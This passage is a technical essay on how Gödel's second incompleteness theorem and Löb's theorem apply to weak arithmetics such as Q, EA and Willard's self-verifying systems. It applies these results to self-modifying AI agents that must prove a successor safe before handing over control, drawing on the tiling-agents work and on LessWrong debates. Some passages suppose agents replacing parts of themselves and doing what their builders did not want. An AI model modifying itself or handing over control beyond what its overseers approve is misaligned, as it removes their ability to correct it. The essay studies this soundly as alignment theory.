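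$$2^{(\log_2 x)^2} = x^{\log_2 x}.$$

The exponent here grows with *x*, whereas multiplication gives only fixed powers such as $x^2$ and $x^3$, so a theory with no function that grows faster than multiplication cannot prove that such numbers always exist. S¹₂ has a function that grows at this rate, and EA has exponentiation, which grows much faster than needed.

Notation also matters for weak theories. The standard numeral for *x* is a 0 with *x* successor symbols in front of it, so a proof that mentioned a 1,000-bit number would need about $2^{1000}$ symbols. To keep proofs short, logicians working with weak theories write numbers in a form close to binary. The way sentences are coded as numbers can matter too, though it makes no difference for strong theories. Visser gives the example of Feferman's 1960 coding, in which the negation of a sentence with code *x* has the code $2 \cdot 3^x$.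 The code of a sentence with *n* negation signs in front is then larger than a tower of *n* threes, and not even EA proves that all such towers exist.

The theory also needs induction to prove that the check succeeds for proofs of every length. Q has no induction. It still meets the checking condition, because it can carry out any particular calculation. But the lack of induction is already a problem for the combining condition, before internal checking, because the usual proof of that condition uses induction to show that any two coded proofs can be joined into one.

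Franks describes two opposing effects of weakening a theory. Its consistency becomes easier to prove, since it is a more modest claim, but the theory has less to prove it with. Near the bottom of the scale, the loss of proving power is the larger effect. EA cannot prove its own consistency or that of Q. This qualifies the order in the table of theories, because EA proves much more than Q but is not stronger in the sense of proving Q consistent.

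Presburger arithmetic can't prove its own consistency for a different reason. It has no multiplication and can't describe its own proofs, so no sentence of its language expresses its consistency. Franks makes the same point about a weak arithmetic that Jacques Herbrand proved consistent in 1931. The proof can be carried out in the theory, but only someone outside the theory can recognise the result as a statement about consistency.

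### Pudlák's theorem for Robinson arithmetic

Pavel Pudlák's *Cuts, consistency statements and interpretations* (1985) provided the method that extends Gödel's theorem to Q. No consistent, computably axiomatised theory that extends Q proves its own consistency. This holds when "proof" has its ordinary meaning of a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by rules such as modus ponens (from *A* and *A* → *B*, infer *B*).

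Within Q, we can define a smaller range of numbers about which Q can prove more than it can about all numbers. One example uses the claim that 0 + *x* = *x*. Two of Q's axioms are *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*), where S(*y*) is the successor of *y*. From these, Q proves that the claim holds for 0, and that if it holds for *x* then it holds for S(*x*). In PA, the claim would then follow for all numbers by induction. Q has no induction, but we can define the numbers up to which the claim holds and work only with those.

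A *cut* is a formula that defines a segment of the numbers that starts at 0, has no gaps, and contains the successor of each of its members. Every cut contains all the ordinary whole numbers, because you can reach each of them from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. But Q's axioms are also true in structures with extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, and a cut can leave out some of these extra numbers. So Q often can't prove that a cut contains every number.

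Robert Solovay found a way to shorten a cut so that it gains useful properties. Suppose *J* is a cut on which addition is associative, and let *J′* contain every *x* such that *y* + *x* is in *J* whenever *y* is in *J*. Then *J′* is closed under addition. If *a* and *b* are in *J′* and *y* is in *J*, then *y* + *a* is in *J*, and so is (*y* + *a*) + *b*, which equals *y* + (*a* + *b*) by associativity. A similar step gives a cut closed under multiplication, and further steps give one closed under $x^{\log_2 x}$, the growth rate required for internal checking. Once the cut is short enough, Q proves that every axiom of S¹₂ holds on it.

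The details are delicate, and Visser thinks the argument in the standard textbook is incomplete. He refers readers to an almost gap-free version in a master's thesis by Rachel Sterken. Given the cut, the proof of Pudlák's theorem is short. Let *T* be a computably axiomatised theory that extends Q, and suppose *T* proves $\mathrm{Con}(T)$.

1. *T* proves that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*. In particular, no number in the cut does.
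2. *T* therefore proves that the numbers in the cut satisfy all the axioms of S¹₂ together with $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. Call this combined theory *V*.
3. Any proof of a contradiction in *V* could be turned into one in *T*, by reading "every number" as "every number in the cut". This translation is simple enough for S¹₂ to prove that it works.
4. Since *V* has $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ as an axiom, it follows that *V* proves $\mathrm{Con}(V)$.
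5. *V* contains S¹₂, so it meets the derivability conditions. By Gödel's second theorem, *V* is inconsistent.
6. By the translation in step 3, *T* is inconsistent too.

*T* itself need not meet the derivability conditions, because the argument transfers the problem to *V*, which does. The argument also works for a theory in another language, such as a set theory, as long as the theory can define numbers that satisfy both Q and the theory's own consistency statement.

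A theory cannot avoid the result by proving only that no number in some cut codes a contradiction, because we could shorten that cut until S¹₂ holds on it and continue from step 2. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* lists this version for definable cuts among the generalisations of Gödel's theorem. However, a theory often can prove that there is no contradiction up to a particular length.

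### What the method needs

Every step of the shortening uses the fact that each number has a successor. If a theory leaves open whether there is a largest number, it may be unable to prove that a segment contains the successor of each of its members, in which case the construction can't start.

A theory can be unable to prove its own consistency even if it does not prove that every two numbers have a sum or a product. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, describes this result, which Solovay communicated to him privately in 1994. It covers natural theories that use ordinary proofs and prove that every number has a successor, that 0 is not a successor, and that different numbers have different successors. These theories may treat addition and multiplication as relations among three numbers ("*x* and *y* have the sum *z*"), as long as the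 relations obey the usual algebraic laws. Solovay did not publish the result, but Willard lists several logicians who later explored approximate versions of it, and credits Pudlák's 1985 article with most of the substance.

Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson had already shown in 1976, by a very different method, that Q does not prove its own consistency. They showed that PA⁻, which adds the usual laws of algebra and order to Q but still has no induction, cannot prove the consistency of a toy theory with two sentences, ⊥ (a contradiction) and ⊥ → ⊥. The toy theory's only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its only rule is modus ponens.

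The toy theory clearly never proves ⊥. Deriving ⊥ by modus ponens requires ⊥ on an earlier line, so no line can be the first to contain ⊥. But the step from "no first line" to "no line at all" is a form of induction, which PA⁻ lacks. Bezboruah and Shepherdson built a structure in which all the axioms of PA⁻ hold and some number codes a "proof" of ⊥ that has infinitely many lines when seen from outside. The proof begins with an endless run of ⊥ → ⊥ and finishes with a run of ⊥ that has an end but no beginning. Each ⊥ follows by modus ponens from ⊥ → ⊥ and an earlier ⊥, so every line obeys the rules.

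PA⁻ can't rule out a contradiction in the toy theory because it has no induction, not because of self-reference. Visser, with help from ChatGPT on the main lemma, gives a version for another way of coding proofs. In that version, the failure persists even if we add to PA⁻ every true statement that an equation or inequality, or a combination of them, holds for all numbers. A designer could therefore give a system a very large stock of true general laws, and it still couldn't prove that this trivial theory is consistent.

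Visser also explains why neither method replaces the other. Bezboruah and Shepherdson's method can't work for EA, because the strange "proof" cannot exist in any structure that satisfies EA. But it does work for R, a theory weaker than Q whose axioms are only particular facts, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and the list of numbers up to 4. Pudlák's method can't work for R. The result for R depends on particular ways of coding proofs, though, so it is less robust than Pudlák's theorem for Q.

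### Does Q's consistency statement express consistency?

The logician Georg Kreisel argued that results of this kind for Q are not meaningful. He held that if Q cannot prove simple facts about proofs, such as that two proofs can be combined, then the formula $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{Q})$ expresses only some algebraic property of numbers in Q, not consistency. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this in their paper and presented their theorem as a response to a technical challenge.

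Franks defends Kreisel against Pudlák's later argument. Q can define a cut on which S¹₂ holds, and the formula does express consistency in S¹₂, but Franks denies that it therefore expresses consistency in Q. He doesn't claim that Q can prove its own consistency, only that the unprovability of one formula doesn't settle the question, because the formula that looks right from outside may not be the right one for so weak a theory.

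Visser replies that we can read the sentences of Q as claims about the ordinary whole numbers, whichever theory we use to prove them. It would be silly to say that a theorem of ZFC can't be proved without the axiom of choice on the ground that the theorem has a different meaning without that axiom. In the same way, $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{Q})$ can keep the meaning it has in PA while we ask whether Q proves it.

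Visser's reading seems more useful for the dispute about AI. A designer who wants a guarantee about a system based on Q will interpret the system's theorems from outside, using all the mathematics they have. Read that way, $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{Q})$ is the guarantee the designer wants, and Q can't prove it. If Franks is right, that doesn't help smoofra much either, because the standard formula would then not express Q's reliability in Q's own terms. Franks leaves open the possibility that a different formula, based on a restricted kind of proof, might suit weak theories better.

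### Unprovable consistency and Löb's theorem

Pudlák's theorem concerns consistency, but $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ is just one instance of the reflection schema, and the Löbian obstacle concerns the whole schema. A theory could conceivably fail to prove that instance and still prove many others for sentences it has not proved. An agent using such a theory might then be able to approve a successor for most practical purposes. We need Löb's theorem itself to rule this out.

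Löb's theorem holds for Q, although the proof in the table above doesn't work there. Visser points out that the theorem follows from Pudlák's argument. Suppose Q proves $\Box S \to S$, where $\Box$ now means provability in Q, and let *T* be Q plus ¬*S*.

Since *T* proves ¬*S*, it also proves ¬$\Box S$, the statement that Q does not prove *S*. This remains true on a cut where S¹₂ holds. S¹₂ can prove that if Q together with ¬*S* is inconsistent, then Q proves *S*. So on the cut, *T* proves its own consistency. By Pudlák's argument, *T* is then inconsistent. Since *T* is Q together with ¬*S*, Q proves *S*. The same reasoning works for every computably axiomatised extension of Q.

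A further claim is that a theory can prove Löb's theorem about itself:

$$T \vdash \Box(\Box S \to S) \to \Box S.$$

*The Unprovability of Consistency* derives this from the three derivability conditions, so it holds in PA and in S¹₂. The known results don't establish it for weaker theories. Visser shows that PA⁻ meets the checking and combining conditions if we choose the proof system and the coding well, and Löb's theorem holds for it. But the logic he establishes for provability in PA⁻ is weaker than the full logic of Löb's theorem. For instance, it doesn't show that the Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency statement, and Visser finds it very implausible that PA⁻ proves that equivalence.

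| Theory | Unable to prove its own consistency | Löb's theorem holds for it | It proves Löb's theorem about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EA with collection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S¹₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA⁻ | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| Q | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| R | Yes, for some codings | Not established by either method | Not established |

The gaps in the last column don't help an agent that wants to approve a successor, because the obstacle is Löb's theorem itself, which the second-to-last column covers. The last column would matter for an agent that had to reason about how Löb's theorem limits another agent.

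### How far below PA the obstacle reaches

In 2013 the defenders of MIRI's work appealed to PA, but a much weaker theory would have been enough. Pudlák's theorem applies to every theory that the evidence on practical mathematics supports using, including RCA₀ and EA. It applies even to the weaker PV₁, which has addition and multiplication among its quickly computable functions and proves the axioms of Q for them.

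Smoofra's point about strength therefore does not help an agent avoid the obstacle, as long as the agent uses ordinary proofs and its theory includes the basic facts of Q. To avoid it, the agent would have to give up something more basic than strong axioms, for example by using a restricted kind of proof or a theory that does not prove that every number has a successor.

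## Theories weak enough to prove their own consistency

An agent can avoid Gödel's limit by giving up the ability to describe proofs, or by keeping that ability and giving up general facts about how numbers grow. Consistent theories of both kinds exist, and they are the strongest support for smoofra's objection.

### Theories that a machine can decide

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition, is decidable, which means that an algorithm can determine whether any sentence in its language is true. Tarski found such an algorithm for the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Engineers use both theories through programs called SMT solvers, such as Microsoft's Z3. A solver can check that an array index computed by adding and subtracting stays inside the array, or that two aircraft on given curved paths keep a minimum distance. However, Michael Fischer and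 Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that any decision algorithm for Presburger arithmetic needs at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps on some sentences of length *n*, for some constant *c* greater than zero.

Adding multiplication to Presburger arithmetic makes Gödel's argument possible, but multiplication doesn't have this effect in the theory of the reals. Gödel's coding needs whole numbers, and no formula in that theory defines them. A formula with one free variable always defines a set of finitely many points and intervals, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many isolated points. If we add the sine function, we can define the whole numbers as the solutions of $\sin(\pi x) = 0$, and the theory is no longer decidable.

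Neither theory can express general claims about what programs do. If one of them had a formula true of exactly the numbers that code halping programs, we could find out whether program *k* halts by applying the decision method to the formula's instance for *k*. No program can decide halting in general, so there is no such formula. The same goes for any other language whose true sentences a machine can decide.

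Solvers still help people verify programs by checking individual steps. To verify a loop, a person or another program proposes an invariant, a condition that should hold before every pass, and the solver checks that a single pass preserves it. Someone then uses induction, outside the solver's theory, to conclude that the condition holds after any number of passes. An agent limited to these theories could check that one step of a simple autopilot is safe, but it could not express the claim that everything its successor will ever prove is true.

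### An axiom about the system that contains it

The computer scientist Dan Willard published a series of articles, starting in 1993, on theories that can describe their own proofs and prove that none of those proofs ends in a contradiction. Each theory includes the statement of its own consistency as an axiom. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, credits Stephen Kleene with showing how to write roughly this kind of axiom.

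The axiom has to describe a list of axioms that includes the axiom itself. The construction behind the diagonal lemma makes this possible. Let *U* be all the other axioms, and let $\Gamma(g)$ be this formula:

*No number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from U together with the sentence that results from putting the numeral for g into the formula with code g.*

If *n* is the code of $\Gamma$, then substituting *n* into the formula with code *n* gives $\Gamma(n)$. So $\Gamma(n)$ states that 0 = 1 can't be proved from *U* together with $\Gamma(n)$, and we can add $\Gamma(n)$ to *U* as an axiom.

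We can write an axiom like this for almost any theory, but it is usually false. If we add one to PA, the enlarged theory proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Adding $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ is safe by comparison, because that sentence is about PA, not the enlarged theory.

Willard keeps the axiom true by restricting growth. *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol* (Willard 2016) reviews one of his systems, ISCE, and tries to improve it. ISCE has no function whose result can be larger than its inputs. It has functions for subtraction and division, but treats addition and multiplication as relations among three numbers. For larger numbers, it has an infinite list of names for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a separate axiom defines each one from 4 upwards as twice the one before. Other numbers come from subtraction, as in 20 = 32 − 8 − 4.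 ISCE therefore proves that each particular number exists, but it doesn't prove that every number has a successor.

Willard argues by contradiction that such systems are consistent. Suppose 0 = 1 has a proof, and let *K* be the smallest number that codes one. The consistency axiom is then false, but it holds for all numbers below *K*, and the other axioms are true. Roughly speaking, then, the proof coded by *K* can reach a contradiction only by using numbers at least as large as *K*. Reaching *K* by doubling takes about $\log_2 K$ axioms, each several bits long. The proof is therefore more than $\log_2 K$ bits long, so its code is larger than *K*, which contradicts the assumption that its code is *K*.

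The argument depends on the named numbers growing slowly. Starting from 2, it takes about 1,000 doublings to reach a number with 1,000 binary digits, but only ten squarings. If each named number were the square of the one before, a fairly short proof could use numbers larger than its own code. Willard found that ISCE stops working in that case.

Willard later tried to replace the endless list of names with a single function, θ, after a suggestion from Pudlák. Under its axioms, θ takes powers of 2 to powers of 2, never gives the value 1, and never gives the same value for two different powers of 2. So if you start from 1 and apply θ *j* times, you get *j* different powers of 2, all greater than 1, and the largest is at least $2^j$. The axioms don't specify which powers these are, so they don't imply that every number has a successor. Willard's argument that this version is consistent relies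 on a conjecture about the length of proofs, which he is nearly certain of but has not proved.

### Why the kind of proof matters

ISCE proves that no ordinary proof leads to a contradiction. Solovay's extension of Pudlák's theorem shows that no natural theory can do this and also prove that every number has a successor. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) uses an example to explain why total addition (the claim that every two numbers have a sum) causes trouble for ordinary proofs. If every two numbers have a sum, then any number can be doubled. Applying this lemma twice proves a new lemma, that any number can be multiplied by 4. Repeating the step gives 16, then 256, and after ten such lemmas, $2^{1024}$. Reusing lemmas makes numbers grow as fast as squaring does, even though the axioms mention only addition.

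Willard therefore has another family of systems, in which addition is total but the consistency axiom covers only a restricted kind of proof, the semantic tableau. A tableau starts from the negation of the sentence you want to prove and breaks it down, together with the axioms, until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. Tableau proofs have no rule for reusing a lemma, so reaching $2^{1024}$ again takes about a thousand separate doublings.

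Willard can let proofs reuse lemmas which say that every number has some checkable property, or that some number has one. The lemmas about multiplying by 4 and 16 have the form "for every number there is another such that", and the system becomes inconsistent if its consistency axiom covers proofs that reuse lemmas of this form. If the theory also proves that every two numbers have a product, even plain tableaux grow too fast, and natural theories can't prove that their tableaux are free of contradictions.

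Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, so a theory with no contradictory tableau has no contradictory ordinary proof either. But a tableau can be enormously longer than the equivalent ordinary proof, and Willard's systems cannot prove that such a tableau always exists. An agent using one of these systems would know that its tableaux never reach a contradiction, but it couldn't conclude the same about its ordinary proofs.

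### Pakhomov's set theory

Pakhomov considers Willard's theories "not completely natural" because some of their axioms come from the diagonal lemma. His 2019 set theory proves its own consistency from axioms about sets, without an axiom about that consistency. The result covers ordinary proofs.

The theory arranges sets in levels. The lowest level is empty, and each later level contains all the subsets of the one before, so the first seven levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and $2^{65{,}536}$ members. One axiom makes two sets equal if they have the same members. Others guarantee that any property picks out a subset of a given set. Another defines a function that takes each set to the lowest level that includes all its members. Each whole number is the set of all smaller numbers, and each particular number has its own axiom guaranteeing that it exists.

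These axioms do not settle whether the levels go on for ever. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite set of them holds in some universe that stops at a finite level. Some number in that universe has no successor, so the theory cannot prove that every number has one.

The same fact suggests a proof of consistency. Suppose someone claims to have derived a contradiction. Let *n* be the largest number whose existence the derivation assumes. All the axioms it uses are true in a universe that stops just above *n*. We can check that every line of the derivation is true there too, so no line can be a contradiction.

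The difficulty is to carry out this reasoning inside so weak a theory, because the universe it needs can be enormous. Pakhomov uses EA as an intermediate step:

1. EA proves that a number *p* cannot code a contradiction in the set theory if there is a number as large as a tower of *p* twos. The derivation coded by *p* assumes only numbers much smaller than *p*, so such a tower leaves room for the finite universe.
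2. EA can't prove that all these towers exist, so it doesn't follow in EA that no number codes a contradiction.
3. In the set theory, a number *x* exists only if there is a level about as large as a tower of *x* twos. Its numbers therefore correspond to the numbers in EA whose towers exist.
4. Pakhomov proves that claims of the form "every number has this checkable property" carry over. If EA proves such a claim for the numbers whose towers exist, the set theory proves it for all of its numbers.
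5. The set theory therefore proves that none of its numbers codes a contradiction.

Pakhomov first proves the exact correspondence for a version with higher-order logic and then adapts the argument to the simpler theory, using a slightly larger range of numbers. The theory also proves that each particular number exists, so its consistency statement covers every proof that anyone could write down. He says the result does not depend much on how we code proofs as numbers, so it is more robust than the results for Robinson's R described earlier.

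### What an agent would lose

Feferman's and Friedman's evidence that weak theories are enough for practice doesn't extend to theories that prove their own consistency. W, RCA₀ and EA all prove that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Pakhomov's theory is extremely weak by comparison, since it and R can each be translated into the other, as Visser noticed.

Willard recovers much of PA by adding axioms. For each sentence *S* saying that all numbers have some checkable property, he adds the axiom "if PA proves *S*, then *S*". His systems then prove every theorem of PA that has this form. They can still fail to prove statements of the form "for every input there is an output", and most claims that an algorithm works have that form.

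In PA we can prove that long multiplication finishes and gives the right product for any two numbers. A system without total multiplication can prove that any result the method gives is right, but not that it always gives one, because that would amount to proving that every two numbers have a product. In a theory without total successor, we could not even prove that a program can always add 1 to its step counter. Pakhomov's theory also leaves open whether the set of all pairs with one member from each of two given sets exists, so we may also be unable to prove that a method that compares every item in one list with every item in another always gives a result.

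These losses may matter less on real machines, where numbers have a fixed maximum size. A typical 64-bit processor returns the product of two numbers as two 64-bit halves. Willard shows that some of his systems prove that both halves always exist, and that rounded floating-point multiplication always has a result. He points out in his 2018 article that they can also prove that ordinary multiplication works for all inputs up to a fixed size. But in his notation, the length of that theorem grows with the number of digits it covers. This hardly matters for 64-bit numbers, but to cover every pair of gigabyte-long numbers, the statement alone would need billions of symbols, while PA covers numbers of every length in one short sentence.

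Willard argues that engineers can do without the fast growth his systems exclude. If you start with 2 and square it 300 times, the result has more binary digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. His argument is fair for the numbers a machine will store, but less convincing for proofs, because a general theorem is often the shortest way to establish a fact about small numbers.

He also conjectures that people could not motivate themselves to think without some instinctive confidence in their own consistency, and that computers will need something similar. In the 2018 article he suggests that self-verifying computers may have to restore the Earth if global warming makes it uninhabitable for mammals. He offers no psychological evidence for the conjecture, and his theorems don't support it.

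One objection is that an axiom asserting consistency is no evidence of it. Willard accepts that such an axiom is less than a full proof, but his aim is to find systems that can contain it without becoming inconsistent, which most theories cannot. The evidence that these systems are consistent comes from outside them. For example, PA proves that if PA is consistent, then so is the version of ISCE built on it.

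### From consistency to trust in a successor

Löb's theorem fails for a self-verifying theory in at least one case, because the theory proves "if 0 = 1 is provable in this theory, then 0 = 1" without proving 0 = 1. An agent deciding whether to rely on a successor needs more instances of the reflection schema than this one, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Consistency does guarantee that some conclusions are true. If a consistent successor can check records of a machine's runs and proves that the machine will never enter a forbidden state, that conclusion must be true, for the same reason as with the Riemann hypothesis. But the agent has to carry out this argument in its own theory, which means proving that for every such failure there is a disproof of the successor's conclusion, with a code larger than the number of the step at which the failure occurs. Self-verifying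 theories lack this kind of growth. According to Willard, essentially no theory weaker than PA can prove "if I prove *S*, then *S*" for every *S* of this form, even when "prove" refers only to tableaux.

Willard does obtain a partial substitute for his restricted proofs, though he only summarises the argument. One of his extended systems proves that if it has a proof that some number has a checkable property, then some number does have it. For a claim about all numbers, such as "the machine is safe at every step", the system proves only that if it has a proof of the claim, then for any number *x*, the claim holds for every number below $\sqrt{x}$. In PA this would give the claim for all numbers, because every number has a square. Willard's system can't prove that every number has a square, so the principle gives the claim only for numbers small enough to have a much larger number above them.

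This could be enough for an agent with a deadline. With $x = 10^{24}$, the principle covers every step below a trillion. An agent could accept a successor's proof of safety for that many steps, even if the successor used the same theory, as long as it kept to the restricted proofs. This is the strongest support in Willard's work for smoofra's position, and it goes well beyond a proof of consistency alone.

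The agent could also accept such claims, without a deadline, from a successor that uses PA, because the agent's system includes the axioms "if PA proves *S*, then *S*". The axiom for 0 = 1 implies that PA is consistent. So although the system can't prove that every two numbers have a product, it is stronger than PA in the sense that matters for successors, and an agent that used it to approve a successor based on PA would be handing over to one with a weaker theory.

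## Why approving a successor costs strength in any theory

Agents that use ordinary theories also have to hand over to successors that use weaker theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes an agent that takes an action only if it has proved, in a fixed theory *T*, that the action achieves the agent's goal.

Suppose the agent controls the gates of a reservoir and must never let it overflow. For each action *b*, let $G_b$ be the sentence that the reservoir does not overflow if the agent takes *b*. The agent may take *b* only if $T \vdash G_b$. If it finds no such proof for any action, it leaves the gates alone, which it already knows is safe.

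Now the agent considers switching on a faster successor that would control the gates by the same rule and with the same theory. Switching it on is also an action, so the agent must first prove that the water will stay in. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves $G_b$. It still has to get from "*T* proves $G_b$" to $G_b$, so for every action open to the successor it needs

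$$T \vdash \Box G_b \rightarrow G_b.$$

Each of these statements is an instance of the reflection schema for *T*. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves the instance for *b* only if it proves $G_b$. The agent can therefore approve the successor only if it can prove that every available action is safe, including those that would cause a flood.

The agent can't rule out that its successor will take even an action that the agent itself has proved disastrous. Suppose the agent has proved that opening all the inflow gates would cause a flood. The successor would open them only if it first proved in *T* that this was safe, so the agent would need to show that *T* has no proof of this false claim. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so if *T* could prove that it has no proof of even one sentence, it would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent *T* cannot do that.

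The difficulty comes from approving proofs in advance. If the successor presents a particular proof, *T* can check it, and so can prove "if this is a proof of *S*, then *S*". But an agent that hands over control needs to prove this for every proof the successor might find, as a participant pointed out in *AI reflection problem*, an earlier LessWrong discussion. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) that a realistic model of self-improvement has to include approval in advance. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as capable as the successor, so an agent building a more capable successor has to reason about those actions in general terms.

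"Tiling" in the title of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper refers to an agent that builds agents like itself, which do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that one such agent trusts a later one if it can prove that whatever the later agent concludes will be true.

### A ladder of theories

An agent can approve a successor if the agent's theory is stronger than the successor's. Let *T*₀ be PA. *T*₁ adds a reflection schema, which is a set of axioms stating that what PA proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same for *T*₁, and so on. Because agents reason about every future time step, the schema should also cover formulas with a variable, stating that for every number *x*, if the earlier theory proves *S*(*x*), then *S*(*x*). Logicians call this uniform reflection.

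| Agent's theory | Next theory down, which it can approve | Something the successor can no longer prove |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₃ | *T*₂ | *T*₂ is consistent |
| *T*₂ | *T*₁ | *T*₁ is consistent |
| *T*₁ | PA | Goodstein's theorem |
| PA | EA | For every *n* there is a number equal to a tower of *n* twos |
| EA | None that contains Q and uses ordinary proofs | |

A system that reasons in PA can still approve a successor that reasons in EA, because PA proves the reflection schema for EA. The sequence of successors ends there, since EA can't prove even that Q is consistent.

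Starting from EA, where the agent has less strength to lose, does not produce a separate ladder, because adding uniform reflection for EA to EA gives PA. To see why the result includes PA's induction axioms, take any formula *A* and let *I*(*x*) be the sentence "if *A*(0) holds, and *A*(*y*) always implies *A*(*y* + 1), then *A*(*x*) holds". EA proves *I*(5) by applying the second condition five times. It also proves that this method gives a proof of *I*(*x*) for every *x*. Uniform reflection then gives *I*(*x*) for all *x*, which is the induction axiom for *A*. The ladder built from EA is therefore the one in the table, starting at EA, and an agent with weaker mathematics starts nearer the bottom.

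The loss of strength depends on the goal, however. In the reservoir example, the agent only needs to know that something never happens. As with the Riemann hypothesis, a consistent theory that can do simple calculations never proves a false claim of this kind. If the agent's theory can prove this fact about consistent theories, as PA can, then to approve a successor the agent only has to prove that the successor's theory is consistent.

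Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the consistency of each theory IΣₙ, which keeps induction only for formulas with at most *n* alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is". Each of these theories also proves that the one below it is consistent. An agent that uses PA could therefore approve a successor that uses IΣ₁₀₀₀, which could approve one that uses IΣ₉₉₉, and so on for about a thousand generations.

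If the goal is for something to happen, such as the delivery of a message, consistency isn't enough, because a consistent theory can prove that the message will arrive even when it won't.

### Strength as a reserve

In practice, an agent can start with a theory far stronger than it needs and give up a little strength with each successor it approves. The extra strength of ZFC would then be useful for trusting successors, whether or not physics needs it.

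An agent can start with enough strength for a very long line of successors. ZFC proves that all the theorems of *T*ₙ are true, for every *n*, so an agent that uses ZFC can approve a successor on *T*ₙ with *n* equal to $10^{18}$. Each agent after that needs only a 60-bit counter and the reflection axioms for the theory one step down. At a thousand handovers a second, the line could continue for about 30 million years. Every theory in the line contains PA, which is enough for nearly all the mathematics in Feferman's survey of physics, so every agent would keep the mathematics it is likely to need.

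In this reply, smoofra's observation leads to a different conclusion. If practical reasoning needs no more than PA, nearly all the strength of ZFC is spare, so an agent can lose some at each handover and still have enough.

An agent may not know which of its actions count as handovers. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one participant asked whether the agent would have to check every action that might change it. Another asked whether Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to commit murder, should also refuse eggs, since the body can turn their cholesterol into testosterone, which can influence aggression. Because the reserve is so large, the agent could deduct one step for every action, but it would still need a proof that each action is acceptable.

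The reserve doesn't help two agents that each need to rely on the other's conclusions. Suppose theory *A* proves that *B* is consistent, and *B* proves that *A* is consistent. If *A* were inconsistent, *B* could prove this by calculation, so *B* would be inconsistent too. *A* can prove this implication, and it also proves that *B* is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, *A* is therefore inconsistent. So two agents that hand a task back and forth can't both approve the other by proof, however strong their theories are. For the same reason, an agent can't approve a successor that will later have to approve a restored copy of the original.

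Another participant in the 2013 thread gave a reason to study the obstacle even if agents never run out of strength. People may well build systems that successfully modify themselves before anyone has a theory in which stable goals make sense, and a system nobody understands is fairly likely to do something its builders did not want. A counter that delays the problem for 30 million years doesn't explain how an agent can reasonably trust another that reasons exactly as it does, though it may be good engineering.

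### Why would a successor change its theory?

The commenter Broolucks asked in the same thread why a successor would use a different theory at all. Proofs are easy to check but hard to find, so an AI would improve its search methods and keep checking the results against the same axioms.

Abram Demski, who later worked at MIRI, answered that an agent that didn't trust its theory would want to change it. Suppose an agent checks its proofs in PA but gives some probability to PA being wrong. It might prefer to cut its axioms down to a set that PA can verify. If the smaller set was still at least as strong as Q, it couldn't verify itself either, so the agent would have the same reason to cut again. Demski added that the agent could probably foresee this cycle, so it wasn't obvious what it would do.

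Broolucks replied that an agent which doubts PA has no reason to trust what PA proves about a weaker theory. If a proof in PA is enough to make the agent trust the weaker theory, then a proof in PA of any other sentence should be enough to make it trust that sentence directly, so the agent doesn't need the weaker theory. The agent could instead judge PA as people do, by its usefulness and by looking for contradictions. Each failure to find one would make it more confident in PA.

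Demski thought this would have a limit. PA's axioms also hold in structures where some infinitely large number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction in PA. In the system of probabilities that Demski was developing, these structures keep a fixed share of the probability no matter how much testing is done. Broolucks answered that even if a weaker theory were more likely to be consistent, the agent could keep PA and be more confident in results that several theories prove.

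In this exchange, Christiano also remarked that he could act on a belief without trusting the process behind it. He gave the example of a machine that acts on the judgements of a box *O*. If *O* judges itself unreliable, the machine still acts on *O*'s judgements, but those actions may now include replacing itself with a machine that uses a better box.

Broolucks seems to be right that doubt about PA is a poor reason to move to a weaker theory. But the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper can't approve a successor that uses *T*, even if it has no doubts about *T* itself. Its rule requires a proof that the successor will meet the goal, and it can't find one if the successor also uses *T*. Broolucks's proposal therefore amounts to a different rule, under which a successor may keep the theory without any proof that the theory is sound.

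People already treat their own theories this way. *Reflective Bayesianism* points out that people who use set theory believe it is consistent without a proof from set theory itself, and would stop using it if they seriously doubted its consistency.

A participant in *AI reflection problem* described a machine that follows a rule of this kind. It has a fixed program *M*, which searches for proofs, and a replaceable program *O*, which acts in the world. When *M* proves that another program would achieve more than *O*, it replaces *O* with that program. *M* never changes, so no new version of it needs approval, and it can find many straightforward improvements to *O* without encountering Löb's theorem.

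This handles Broolucks's case well as long as the new program only has to search faster or calculate better, or sends its proofs back to *M* for checking. The obstacle returns if the new program acts on its own proofs in *M*'s theory, because *M* then has to prove in advance that those proofs are reliable. *M* also reasons as if programs were outside the world they act on, so *O* could damage the hardware that *M* runs on. Another participant asked whether *M* wouldn't have to reason about changes to itself after all if it took this into account.

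### Proposals that keep proof as the standard

Fallenstein proposed a way for every agent in a line to use the same theory, called *parametric polymorphism*. The theory is PA with a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and with axioms of the following form:

*If κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves S(κ), then S(κ − 1).*

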